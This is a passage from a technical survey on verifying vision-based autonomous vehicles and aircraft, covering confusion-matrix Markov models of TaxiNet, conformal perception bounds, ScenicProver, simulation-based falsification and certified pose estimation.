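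Their other change redefines what counts as an error. A car that stops for one pedestrian also stops for three, so its detector only needs to report whether anyone is there. If a detector finds each pedestrian with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it finds all three only 51% of the time but at least one of them 99% of the time. A matrix whose classes are statements such as "there is a pedestrian" records the second probability. When they tested a pretrained detector on recorded street scenes, both changes made the results for the whole system less pessimistic.

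### TaxiNet as a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the same idea to TaxiNet with measured error rates. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three ranges, and computed one confusion matrix for each quantity from 11,108 images supplied by their industrial partner. These matrices replace the camera and the network in the model. The model's size depends only on the number of bands and ranges, so a larger network would be no harder to analyse.

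TaxiNet assigned 62% of the images to the correct position band and 70% to the correct heading range. It did much better when the aircraft was pointing left (96% correct) than when it was pointing right (52%), perhaps because of where the camera is mounted. Because of this difference, an aircraft in the model that is in the outermost band on the right and pointing right has a 17% probability of leaving the taxiway on its next move, compared with 1.6% in the mirror-image position on the left.

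The system also has a run-time guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. A tool called Prophecy searched a separate set of 5,554 images for patterns of neuron activity that occurred only when an estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern, a combination of eight conditions on individual neurons, matched 755 images. The guard rejects every image that matches one of the selected patterns. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. Their average position error was 1.07 metres, compared with 1.19 without the guard, and their average heading error was 6.4 degrees, compared with 7.9. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts.

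Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft breaks one of its two limits within a given number of moves, starting on the centreline and pointing ahead. They published the results as curves. The transition probabilities in their published model give these values:

| Moves | Leaves the taxiway, no guard | Leaves the taxiway, with guard | Exceeds the heading limit, no guard | Exceeds the heading limit, with guard |
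|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 4.6% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 29 | 21.2% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 13.3% |

After about ten moves, the risk per move settles at 2.3% of the remaining runs without the guard and 1.2% with it. The guard roughly halves the risk, although it improves the network's accuracy by only a few percentage points.

These percentages are not predictions for a real aircraft. The chain, like the model used to derive the weakest assumption, lets a single estimate move the aircraft across a whole band. It also draws each error independently of earlier ones and treats position and heading errors as independent of each other.

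The independence assumption makes the guard in particular look better than it is. If each image has a 17.9% chance of failing the check, regardless of the one before, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million, so the system almost never aborts in the model. But if the guard rejects an image because the taxiway is wet, it will probably reject the next nine as well, and the real system would then abort far more often. Aborting means stopping, which may be safe for a taxiing aircraft but is not safe for every vehicle.

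The entries of the matrices are uncertain because they come from a limited number of images. The outermost band on the left, for example, has only 398. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used another tool, FACT, which computes a confidence interval for the probability of failure from the number of observations behind each entry. The intervals were narrower with the guard. The computation finished within two hours only for at most three moves, and only after they removed every transition that never occurred in the data. In a smaller test, removing such transitions hardly changed the interval, but their true rates may not be zero. For example, the network never mistook the outermost left band for a band on the right in 398 images, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.75% at 95% confidence.

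A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. The analysis assumes that the images are independent samples from the conditions of use and that these conditions do not change. TaxiNet is much less accurate on dark images than on bright ones, so an average error rate over both is too high for a noon run and too low for an evening run. The images within a run are also not independent, because an aircraft that starts taxiing in the dark usually stays in the dark.

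### Conformal prediction

Confusion matrices require a finite number of classes. For continuous estimates, conformal prediction uses a sample of past errors to compute a bound that the next error will stay within with a chosen probability. It only requires the past and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. The method makes no assumption about the shape of that distribution or how the network works.

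Suppose there are 99 measured errors and the bound should hold with a probability of 95%. One sorts the errors by size and takes the 95th smallest as the bound. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the bound. For N measured errors and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the error with rank

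⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this number is greater than N, the sample is too small and the bound is infinite.

The guarantee is an average over both calibration samples and states. One unlucky sample of 99 errors may therefore give a bound that holds only 92% of the time. The average over states matters more for control. Suppose a car spends 90% of its time near the lane centre, where its estimates stay within the bound 99.9% of the time. The overall figure can still be 95% if the bound holds only 51% of the time near the edge, where an error is most likely to cause an accident. A perception contract has to hold in each state the vehicle may reach, which ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee.

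Frames from the same run are not exchangeable either. A common workaround applies the method separately to each time step, comparing only errors that occurred at the same step in different runs, and combines the results with the union bound. For a run of 90 steps and an overall confidence of 95%, each step then needs a confidence of 99.94%, which takes at least 1,799 calibration runs. Another solution treats each run as one observation and uses its largest error as the score. Only the runs then have to be exchangeable, so errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, and 19 runs are enough for a finite bound at 95% confidence. The drawback is that the largest errors in the runs set the bound for every time step.

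A conformal bound can supply the error margin that a measurement-robust barrier function needs, with a stated probability that the margin is large enough. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to design safe controllers for systems with noisy sensors. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists their work among several applications of conformal prediction to safety.

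### Bounds that depend on the state

Waite and colleagues deal with the problem of the single worst moment by dividing the state space into regions. They record the largest perception error in each region during each calibration run, then use conformal prediction to compute an error bound for each region. With M regions and an overall failure probability α, each bound may fail with probability α/M, so by the union bound they all hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − α.

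The rest of the argument, its correctness half, involves no statistics. A reachability tool computes the set of states the system can reach while the errors stay within their bounds. The actual run can leave this set only after an error exceeds its bound. The conformance half shows that this happens in a run with probability at most α, so the system stays inside the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. The fitted contracts could not support this conclusion because they give only the share of frames that conform, not a probability for the whole run.

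The choice of regions affects how wide the computed set is. Waite and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate solutions, to search for good region boundaries. The search gives extra weight to regions the system visits often and to early errors, which have the most time to grow. They used 500 runs for this search and another 1,500 to calculate the bounds.

They tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image, while the controller receives the true speed. They blurred the images in a way that was absent from the network's training data, which made its errors much larger in some positions than in others. With a single error bound for the whole track, the set of possible positions grew to a width of 0.94 on a track 1.8 units long. Bounds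 that varied with time reduced this to 0.23, and separate bounds for seven regions of the track reduced it to 0.12. Using seven regions took five times as long to compute as using time-based bounds, because the tool has to follow several cases separately whenever the possible positions span more than one region.

The guarantee held despite the blur because the calibration runs had the same blur. Conformal prediction requires calibration runs that resemble the runs in use, but it doesn't require a good network. A follow-up study, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), checked the bounds on 2,000 new runs. Depending on the set of regions, between 94.7% and 96.1% of the runs stayed within the bounds, close to the target of 95%. Allowing some regions a higher failure probability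 than others made little difference. For the full range of starting positions, the computation with seven regions took 256 hours.

Even these bounds do not give a guarantee for each starting state. The 95% is a rate over runs whose starting positions follow the same distribution as the calibration data, so the failures could all come from one end of the starting range. The guarantee also applies only to the controller that produced the calibration runs. A new controller would take the car through different states, and Waite and colleagues leave that case to future work. A 95% rate is also low for a safety-critical system. Higher confidence requires more runs and gives wider bounds, because the bounds must then cover rarer, larger errors.

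### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

Different parts of a vehicle's sensing system come with different kinds of evidence that they work. A manufacturer may guarantee a radar's accuracy, an engineer may prove that a filter works correctly, and a neural network may only have been tested. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such evidence into one statement about the whole system. The tool builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, such as a road with varying weather and traffic.

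Contracts in ScenicProver apply to whole runs. Each piece of evidence yields a lower bound p on the probability that a random run satisfies the contract, along with a confidence c that the bound is correct. For tests, the tool simulates a fixed number of independent runs and calculates p from the number of successes. Since each test is a complete run, correlation between frames does not invalidate the bound. A proof checked by the proof assistant Lean gives p = 1. Users can also assume a value of p, which the tool lists as an assumption in its final report.

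To combine the contracts of two components, the tool adds their failure probabilities. If the contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least 99% and 98%, both hold with probability at least 97%. This follows from the union bound, so it is true even if their failures are correlated. If the confidence levels for the two contracts are c₁ and c₂, the confidence in the combined result is c₁ × c₂, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent.

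Vin and colleagues also introduce an operation called weak merge, for a component with different evidence in different conditions. If a proof covers sunny scenes, the tool counts each sunny scene it draws as a success and simulates only the others.

Their main example is an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports, because it either is one of the two accurate readings or lies between them. Both guarantees applied in 35% of the scenes, so the tool had to test only the other 65%. They assumed at least a 99% probability that full braking slows the car as specified.

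After eight hours of simulation, the tool showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with at least 94.59% probability. Testing without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55% in the same time. The combined method exceeded that figure within 15 minutes.

In another example, a drone had to fly along a wall in wind, and the guarantees for its two position sensors covered 53% of the scenes. After eight hours, the combined method showed a success probability of at least 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone. This halved the upper limit on the failure probability, roughly as expected from skipping half of the simulations. The Lean proofs for the braking system took a lot of manual work. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and it doesn't have to be trusted because Lean checks every proof.

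Neither example contains a perception network. The braking system's "camera" outputs the true distance plus a small random error, and the drone's sensors are similar. The method would also treat a real network as a black box to test, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated images resemble real ones. Vin and colleagues claim soundness only for the simulated system. Their guarantees also depend on the scene description. For the same car, a program that generates rain in 10% of scenes gives a different probability from one that generates it in 40%.

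## Searching simulations for contract violations

If a network rarely makes an error that causes an accident, random testing may need a very large number of runs to reveal it, so researchers also search for such errors deliberately. In falsification, a program chooses the conditions of each simulated run, such as the time of day or the moment a pedestrian steps into the road, and uses the results of earlier runs to pick conditions closer to failure. A run that breaks the requirement is called a counterexample.

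Falsification can find harmful violations of a perception contract even if nobody has written the contract down, because a simulated run that starts inside the invariant can fail only if some estimate violates the contract.

### Robustness scores

A pass-or-fail verdict gives the search nothing to follow until it happens to hit a failure. Falsification tools therefore calculate a robustness score, which is positive if the run meets the requirement, negative if it breaks it, and closer to zero the narrower the margin. The rules follow the structure of the temporal-logic formula:

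- The score of "y is greater than c" is y − c.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the run, and "eventually" takes the highest.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested a self-driving car against the requirement that it always stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian, measured between their centres. The score is the smallest distance during the run, in metres, minus 2.5. In one simulation, the pedestrian set off after 8.5 seconds and the smallest distance was 4.05 metres, for a score of 1.55. In another, the pedestrian set off after 11.53 seconds and paused longer in the road. The smallest distance was then 1.91 metres, for a score of −0.59, which violated the requirement.

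If x stands for the scenario parameters, here the pedestrian's timing and path, falsification becomes an optimisation problem:

minimise score(run(x)) over all permitted x

The search can stop once the score falls below zero. The method needs only a simulator and a formula, so it also works for networks that are too large to verify. When a requirement joins several quantities with "and", a margin of 2 metres counts as smaller than a margin of 5 degrees unless the engineer rescales them.

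### Where perception errors decide safety

Optimisation works well with a handful of parameters but not with raw images. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million adjustable values. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, avoid searching most of this space by first finding out where the network's answer matters:

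1. Replace the network with a stand-in that is always right, and find the starting conditions from which the system is safe.
2. Do the same with a stand-in that is always wrong.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe with the first stand-in and unsafe with the second. These form the "region of uncertainty".
4. Search for images from this region that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete system with those images to find out whether it fails.

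One test of the method used an emergency-braking system approaching a stationary car. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on a camera and an image classifier for warnings. The starting speed ranged from 0 to 40 miles per hour and the starting distance from 0 to 60 metres. Only starts beyond 30 metres could belong to the region of uncertainty, because at shorter range the system ignores the classifier.

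To search for misclassified images, they generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying only its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. A sample of 1,000 pictures, spread evenly over these three parameters, showed that the classifier AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. They then simulated the braking system with such pictures and scored each run by the smallest distance to the obstacle. When the car started at 25 miles per hour from 40 metres away, the score was −24.60, meaning that it continued 24.6 metres past the point of collision. Starting at 27 miles per hour from 45 metres away gave a score of −23.86, but this rose to 9.09 when they moved the obstacle to the side of the picture, where AlexNet recognised it.

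Other misclassifications were harmless. In one case, the car started 50 metres away at 28 miles per hour and still stopped with 9.93 metres to spare. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, which made no difference because the radar covers that range. A test of the classifiers alone would have counted all these errors equally.

The region of uncertainty is a rough first step towards a perception contract. Where the system fails even with perfect perception, no contract can help, and the engineer has to change the controller. Inside the region, a contract must forbid at least some errors. Where both stand-ins are safe, it can often permit any estimate, as in the TaxiNet cell "centre, ahead", where all nine estimates are harmless. But the region shows only where errors matter, while a contract also specifies which errors matter. A yes-or-no classifier has only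 one wrong answer, but a distance estimate can be wrong in many ways, so an "always wrong" stand-in would have to pick one.

Being wrong only some of the time can also be worse than always being wrong. Suppose a car reaches a junction as another vehicle approaches from the side. The car waits if it detects the vehicle immediately, and may get across in time if it never does. But if it detects the vehicle only when halfway across, it may stop in the vehicle's path. The stand-in that always detects the vehicle and the one that never does are both safe here, so the method would leave this case out of its search. A contract's correctness proof includes this case because it covers every permitted estimate at every step.

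### Scenic, VerifAI and the redesign of TaxiNet

A falsifier needs a description of the scenes it may try. Placing cars on a road at random would mostly produce unrealistic or physically impossible traffic, as Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) point out in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*. They address this with Scenic, the language behind ScenicProver. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over how the objects in them behave, and it can impose conditions, such as requiring a car to face along its lane. The user can restrict a test to the intended operating conditions or to variants of a known accident.

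*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a toolkit of the same name that draws scenes from such a program, runs them in a simulator, calculates their robustness scores and stores the results in a table for later analysis. The toolkit can choose the next test in several ways. Random sampling follows the distribution in the program, and a Halton sequence spreads the tests evenly. Bayesian optimisation uses past scores to predict where a low score is likely. Cross-entropy sampling gradually shifts the distribution towards the scenes with the worst scores.

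In the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues connected VerifAI to the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without telling them what images it was trained on, so they did not know where it might be weak. Their Scenic program varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. The score is therefore 1.5 metres minus the largest deviation after the tenth second.

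No clever search was necessary. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% it left the runway altogether. Plotting the scores against each parameter pointed to several causes:

- In the early morning, when the light was dim, the aircraft consistently failed to follow the line.
- About 1,450 metres along, another runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. Aircraft that started near this point reached scores of about −30, which means they strayed more than 30 metres.
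- On clear afternoons the results fluctuated, although the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture at those hours. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

The shadow experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changed only the suspected cause. Such an experiment would have been hard to arrive at by altering individual pixels.

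They then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as the original, drawn from their own Scenic programs:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

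The first two retrained networks performed consistently throughout the day but still failed at the intersection. The last one rarely left the runway there, though it typically strayed by several metres, and it did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway. Adding failures to an existing training set was less successful. The researchers continued training the network that had an 82% success rate, using 20% more images. Ordinary images raised its success rate to 85%, images chosen by the cross-entropy sampler left it at 82%, and images of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%. Engineers therefore can't work out how to repair a network just from a list of counterexamples. Fremont and colleagues say that the remaining failure rate of 14% is clearly too high for a safety-critical system.

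### From counterexamples to an abstraction of perception

*Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) gives the example of a car that should change lanes when traffic cones come within 15 metres. The falsifier found a scene in which perception placed a cone at 14.5 metres when it was 30 metres away. An engineer could retrain the network with such images, or leave it alone and redesign the controller to expect such errors.

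*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2019) automates the redesign of a controller that fails in simulation. The method starts with a perception model in which every estimate is correct and computes a controller that is safe in that model. VerifAI then searches the full simulator for runs in which this controller fails. The program groups the true states and estimates from those runs into clusters, draws the smallest box around the states in each cluster, and fits upper and lower limits to the estimates inside it. This gives a new perception model that allows a range of estimates in each box. The program computes a controller for this model, and the cycle repeats until the search finds no more failures.

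They applied the method to a lane-keeping car whose steering command is a weighted sum of its heading error and its estimated distance from the lane centre. The weights were initially −0.5 for heading and −0.8 for distance, and after 11 failed runs they were −3.93 and −0.63. The new controller relied mostly on the heading because a compass and a map supplied it accurately, while the camera's distance estimates were unreliable away from the centre. Uniformly random tests had revealed TaxiNet's failures but not these.

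The other example was a car that must brake for cones without being hit by the vehicle behind it. When the estimated distance is above a threshold, the controller ignores it and only slows down. The first threshold was 25 metres, but the falsifier found runs in which the network greatly underestimated the distance and the car braked so hard that the vehicle behind ran into it. In some later failures, a broken-down car had nearly the same colour as the cones. The final model, based on 40 counterexamples, led to a threshold of 16.5 metres and allowed for the network missing the cones entirely beyond 35.2 metres.

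The final model resembles a perception contract, and the controller is designed to be safe for every estimate the model allows. But conformance is much weaker, because the model includes only errors from failed runs and assumes perfect perception outside the boxes. The 2021 overview by Fremont and colleagues describes such an abstraction as conservative, but Ghosh and colleagues write that they do not aim to cover every possible output. A new controller may also take the car to states absent from earlier counterexamples, so they have to search again after each redesign.

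### Tolerable errors in an automatic landing

Falsification can also estimate a system's error tolerance before perception is added to the loop. Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, studied a simulated twin-engine aircraft on its last 800 metres of approach. They fed the controller the true state, with noise added to one quantity at a time. They increased the noise until the falsification tool Breach found a violation, and took the largest noise level at which it found none as the tolerable error. The limits included 6.5 metres for sideways position, 2.5 degrees for heading and 16% for height above the runway.

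They then compared these limits with the errors of the vision system, which combines a neural network with conventional image processing. The system's average sideways error was 0.28 metres and its average heading error was 0.04 degrees. All errors in the test landings were within the limits, and the landings met the requirement.

The limits amount to a contract with one error bound per quantity, but the evidence for them is weak. Breach tested only five samples at each noise level. If 10% of the possible noise sequences caused a failure, five random samples would miss all of them 59% of the time. Varying one quantity at a time also can't reveal failures that require errors in two quantities at once, such as position and heading.

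In a further test, Shoouri and colleagues started the approach from a grid of positions up to 10 metres off the correct path. With the true state, the aircraft coped with sideways deviations from −6 to 7 metres and height deviations from −9 to 8. With the vision system, these ranges shrank to −4 to 6 and −7 to 6, and their limits were less clear because the vision errors were erratic. Complete vision failures usually occurred because the aircraft had begun to oscillate so severely that the runway disappeared from the picture. None of the tests included wind, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Refining Perception Contracts* that the study did not consider environmental changes such as lighting.

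### Adaptive stress testing

A falsifier that only minimises the score may find a failure so far-fetched that nobody would repair it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. It treats the environment as a player that disturbs the system at every step and trains it by reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards. The player loses points for improbable disturbances and incurs a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. If p(a) is the probability of disturbance a and the disturbances are independent, its task is to

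maximise p(a₁) × p(a₂) × … × p(aₙ), subject to the run ending in failure

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied this method to a small neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images of 8 by 16 pixels. In 400 ordinary simulations under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was never more than about 1 metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then allowed the search algorithm to alter every pixel slightly. Searching over all 128 pixels at each step would have been impractical, so the algorithm chose only the strength and direction of the disturbance, and the neural network verifier Marabou calculated the pixel changes that shifted the steering command furthest.

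On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure with changes of up to 0.027 per pixel, but with 0.028 it steered the aircraft more than 10 metres off the line in 26 steps. At 0.035, it unexpectedly turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, building up a swing like a pendulum's, because pushing constantly to the left was not enough. The aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to mislead. When the researchers replayed the disturbances from other starting points, only the aircraft that crossed in a gap reached the edge of the taxiway.

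The gap is a weakness that an engineer can address, but "most probable" means little here because the researchers assumed that small pixel changes are more probable than large ones, without measuring how often any of them occur. No puddle or skid mark would produce a sequence of changes calculated to mislead one particular network. The search also did not always find the most probable failure by its own measure. At a limit of 0.035, it found a failure with a log-probability of −148 when it could choose from two disturbances, but only a less probable one, at −250, when it could choose from six that included the same two.

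*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) uses more realistic disturbances. It adds simulated rain to laser scans from 123 driving scenes recorded in clear weather, using a physical model of how drops scatter the beams. The system counted as failing if it lost track of a vehicle, misplaced it by more than 2 metres, or mispredicted its future position by more than 15 metres. With rain of 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, the search found failures in 51.2% of the scenes, compared with 25.1% for random sampling. With rain of 5 to 15 millimetres per hour, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%.

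Because the scenes are recordings, the estimates have no effect on how the car drives. The method therefore finds perception errors without showing whether they would cause an accident. Delecki and colleagues leave the choice of thresholds to manufacturers and policymakers. A perception contract could supply these thresholds, with a limit for each situation instead of 2 metres everywhere.

### When a search finds nothing

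A failed search shows only that one method found no failure in a given number of runs over the scenes it was allowed to try. The choice of method can affect the result. Disturbances found by Marabou drove an aircraft off the taxiway, but when Julian and colleagues instead used the best of 5,000 random disturbances per image at the same strength, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres. Perception makes the search harder because the score can change abruptly, for example when a shadow enters the frame, so nearby tests may give no warning of a failure.

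A failed search does not yield a failure rate either. The pedestrian study drew its 1,294 simulations at random from a Scenic program, so the 2% of runs that were unsafe is an estimate of the failure rate for that program. A search that uses earlier results to choose new scenes concentrates on those that seem likely to fail, so the share of failures among them does not measure how common failures are. ScenicProver therefore uses independent random runs for its probability bounds.

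Interest in these methods has grown slowly. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024), which searches for faults in learned controllers, reports only a few early attempts to falsify systems with AI components. In their 2025 survey, Mitra and colleagues list applications of Scenic and VerifAI to cars, taxiing aircraft, drones and indoor robots, but warn that simulation alone may not give enough confidence for safety-critical use. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that their method could produce a proof if a verifier replaced the simulations with the two stand-ins and covered the whole region of uncertainty. That would require checking every image the camera could record there.

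### From the simulator to the test track

A system that fails in simulation may behave differently in reality because the rendered images look different to the network or because the vehicle moves differently. Fremont and colleagues measured this difference for the pedestrian scenario by building a digital copy of a test track in California. They selected seven of their simulated tests and repeated them 23 times on the real track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

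Two of the tests had been unsafe in simulation. Five of their eight runs on the track were also unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. The other five tests had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 runs on the track were safe. Simulation was thus a useful guide to which tests were worth running on the track, where eight people needed half a day just to set up the equipment.

Perception caused only one of the six unsafe runs, the collision, in which the software lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second. In four others the planning software was at fault, mostly because it kept switching between yielding and driving on, and in one the car mispredicted the pedestrian's path. A counterexample for the whole vehicle therefore doesn't necessarily violate the perception contract. To check, the engineer has to compare the estimates with the ground truth or, as in the TaxiNet study,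 repeat the run with correct values.

To compare the paths in detail, Fremont and colleagues fed the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator. They measured the worst mismatch between two paths, in metres or seconds. An upper limit on this mismatch would let a safety guarantee carry over from simulation to reality. In the four runs with accurate position data, the average mismatch was between 5 and 11, far too much for a safety margin of 2.5 metres. Even repeated simulations of the same test differed by 1 to 4. In the one supposedly safe test that went wrong, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres.

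## Proving that a network meets its contract with a model of the camera

A simulator renders one image at a time, so a search through it only samples the images a camera might record. A proof of conformance has to cover all of them. To make such a proof possible, the engineer replaces the camera with an image model that a verifier can analyse. This is a function ŝ that takes the true state x and a few numbers z, which stand for everything else that affects the picture, and returns an image. Joined to the perception module h, it gives a single function from state to estimate, and conformance becomes

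for every x in R and every z in Z, h(ŝ(x, z)) lies in M(x)

where R is the invariant, Z is the range of the extra numbers and M(x) is the set of permitted estimates.

A range of positions and headings now defines the verifier's input region, instead of a formula for all the pixel arrays that show a runway. The input is also smaller. In the taxiing problem, two state variables and two extra numbers replace 128 pixels.

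The engineer divides R into cells and has the verifier check each one. In the one-dimensional example, the permitted estimates at position x run from 2x − 1.6 to 2x + 1.6. In the cell from 0.5 to 0.6, any estimate between −0.4 and 2.6 is permitted at every position, so the verifier has to show that the network's output stays in that range for all x in the cell and all z in Z.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

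The simplest method, interval propagation, passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. Suppose the input t lies between 1 and 2, one neuron computes t + 1, another computes t, and the output is the first minus the second. The two neurons have ranges of 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, so interval propagation puts the output between 0 and 2. The output is always 1, but the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same t.

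Linear bound propagation keeps this information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of constants. In the example, the bounds are t + 1 and t, and their difference is exactly 1. It loses precision only at nonlinear steps, most often at the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a neuron's value has the same sign for all inputs in the cell, its ReLU is linear there and the bound is exact. If the value t ranges from −1 to 1, the tightest straight line above the ReLU is 0.5t + 0.5. At t = 0 this line gives 0.5, but the ReLU's output is 0.

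Each ambiguous neuron adds a gap, and later layers amplify and combine these gaps. The wider bounds make more neurons ambiguous in the next layer, so the bounds loosen as networks grow. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the standard remedy, branch and bound. The verifier divides the problem, either by cutting the input range into pieces or by splitting an ambiguous neuron into its positive and negative cases, then bounds each part separately. Splitting k ambiguous neurons can produce up to 2^k cases.

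Experiments by Akinwande and colleagues give an idea of the network and image sizes that verifiers can handle in 2026. Their perception networks estimate a car's distance to an obstacle from colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the proofs cover the whole control loop over many steps. In about 10 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, they verified 120 small cells of starting states for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters. For a network of similar size that uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, they verified 55 cells. They verified 10 for an attention network with 1.73 million parameters, which was the most accurate of the three, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the others. A conformance check covers only one step, so it should work on somewhat larger networks. But a full-size TaxiNet image has 216,000 values, compared with 3,072 for each image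 in these experiments.

### A camera written as a network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, objected that researchers had tested earlier abstractions of perception, including those of Hsieh and colleagues and Katz and colleagues, only on samples. They instead derived their image model from the geometry of a pinhole camera, in which all light passes through a single point. A runway corner X metres to the side and Z metres ahead therefore appears fX/Z from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length.

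A ReLU network can't compute the division exactly, because it can only compute functions made of linear pieces. Santa Cruz and Shoukry remove the division by changing coordinates. They describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edge lines appear in the image, instead of in metres and degrees. Whether a line crosses a given pixel then depends only on the signs of a few sums, which ReLUs can compare. The resulting network has hand-set weights and reproduces the pinhole image exactly. It needs 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or about 35,000 for two lines and a 16-by-16-pixel image.

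A second network, with two layers of 128 neurons, turns the image directly into a command for the aircraft's pitch. It produces no estimate, so the requirement applies to the command, but the argument has the same two parts as a perception contract, correctness and conformance. For correctness, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the state space into 4,096 cubes and calculate from the aircraft's dynamics how far the command may deviate from its value at each cube's centre. For conformance, a network verifier checks that the joined network stays within this margin throughout the cube. They conclude that the network is safe. The verifier took an average of 76 seconds per cube, and they show times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500. At that rate, all 4,096 would take about 86 hours.

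However, the proof shows only that the aircraft avoids one unsafe region for 20 steps, or two seconds, while flying at constant speed and always heading towards the runway. The image model contains two white lines on a black background and leaves out the centreline, terrain, shadows, clouds and sensor noise.

### Pose estimation with a certified error

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extend the hand-built camera to any flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign, in black-and-white images of 640 by 480 pixels. They use the camera model to train the perception network as well as to certify it. The network estimates the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the object. They bound its error by

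(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error they measure on a grid of poses, and η is the grid spacing. L₁ limits how fast the image can change with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate can change with the image. Two poses that produce the same image can be at most δ apart. They found no two grid poses with identical images, so they set δ to zero.

For a road sign between 0.35 and 1.5 metres from the camera, the grid spacing was 50 millimetres and the largest measured error was 375 millimetres. With L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.165, the bound is 50 × 1.165 + 375, or about 434 millimetres. The bound on the orientation error is 21.8 degrees. For a small model of runway markings, 30 centimetres long and up to 4 metres away, the bounds are 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees. Most errors were much smaller than these bounds, with medians of 57 millimetres for the sign and 128 for the runway.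 The best conventional algorithms had median errors of about 4 millimetres on the sign, but they gave no usable answer for at least 14% of the poses and were sometimes wrong by more than 60 degrees.

The proof of the bound has a gap. It requires a finite L₁, but a black-and-white pixel flips from 0 to 1 at a single point as the camera moves, so the image's rate of change has no finite limit. Santa Cruz and colleagues use the value 1 without deriving it. The evidence for the 434-millimetre bound is therefore the test on 1.58 million grid poses. The additional synthetic test poses came from the same grid, so they don't show how large the error is between grid points. A model with grey edge pixels, which brighten gradually as the sign covers them, could have a finite L₁ and might close the gap.

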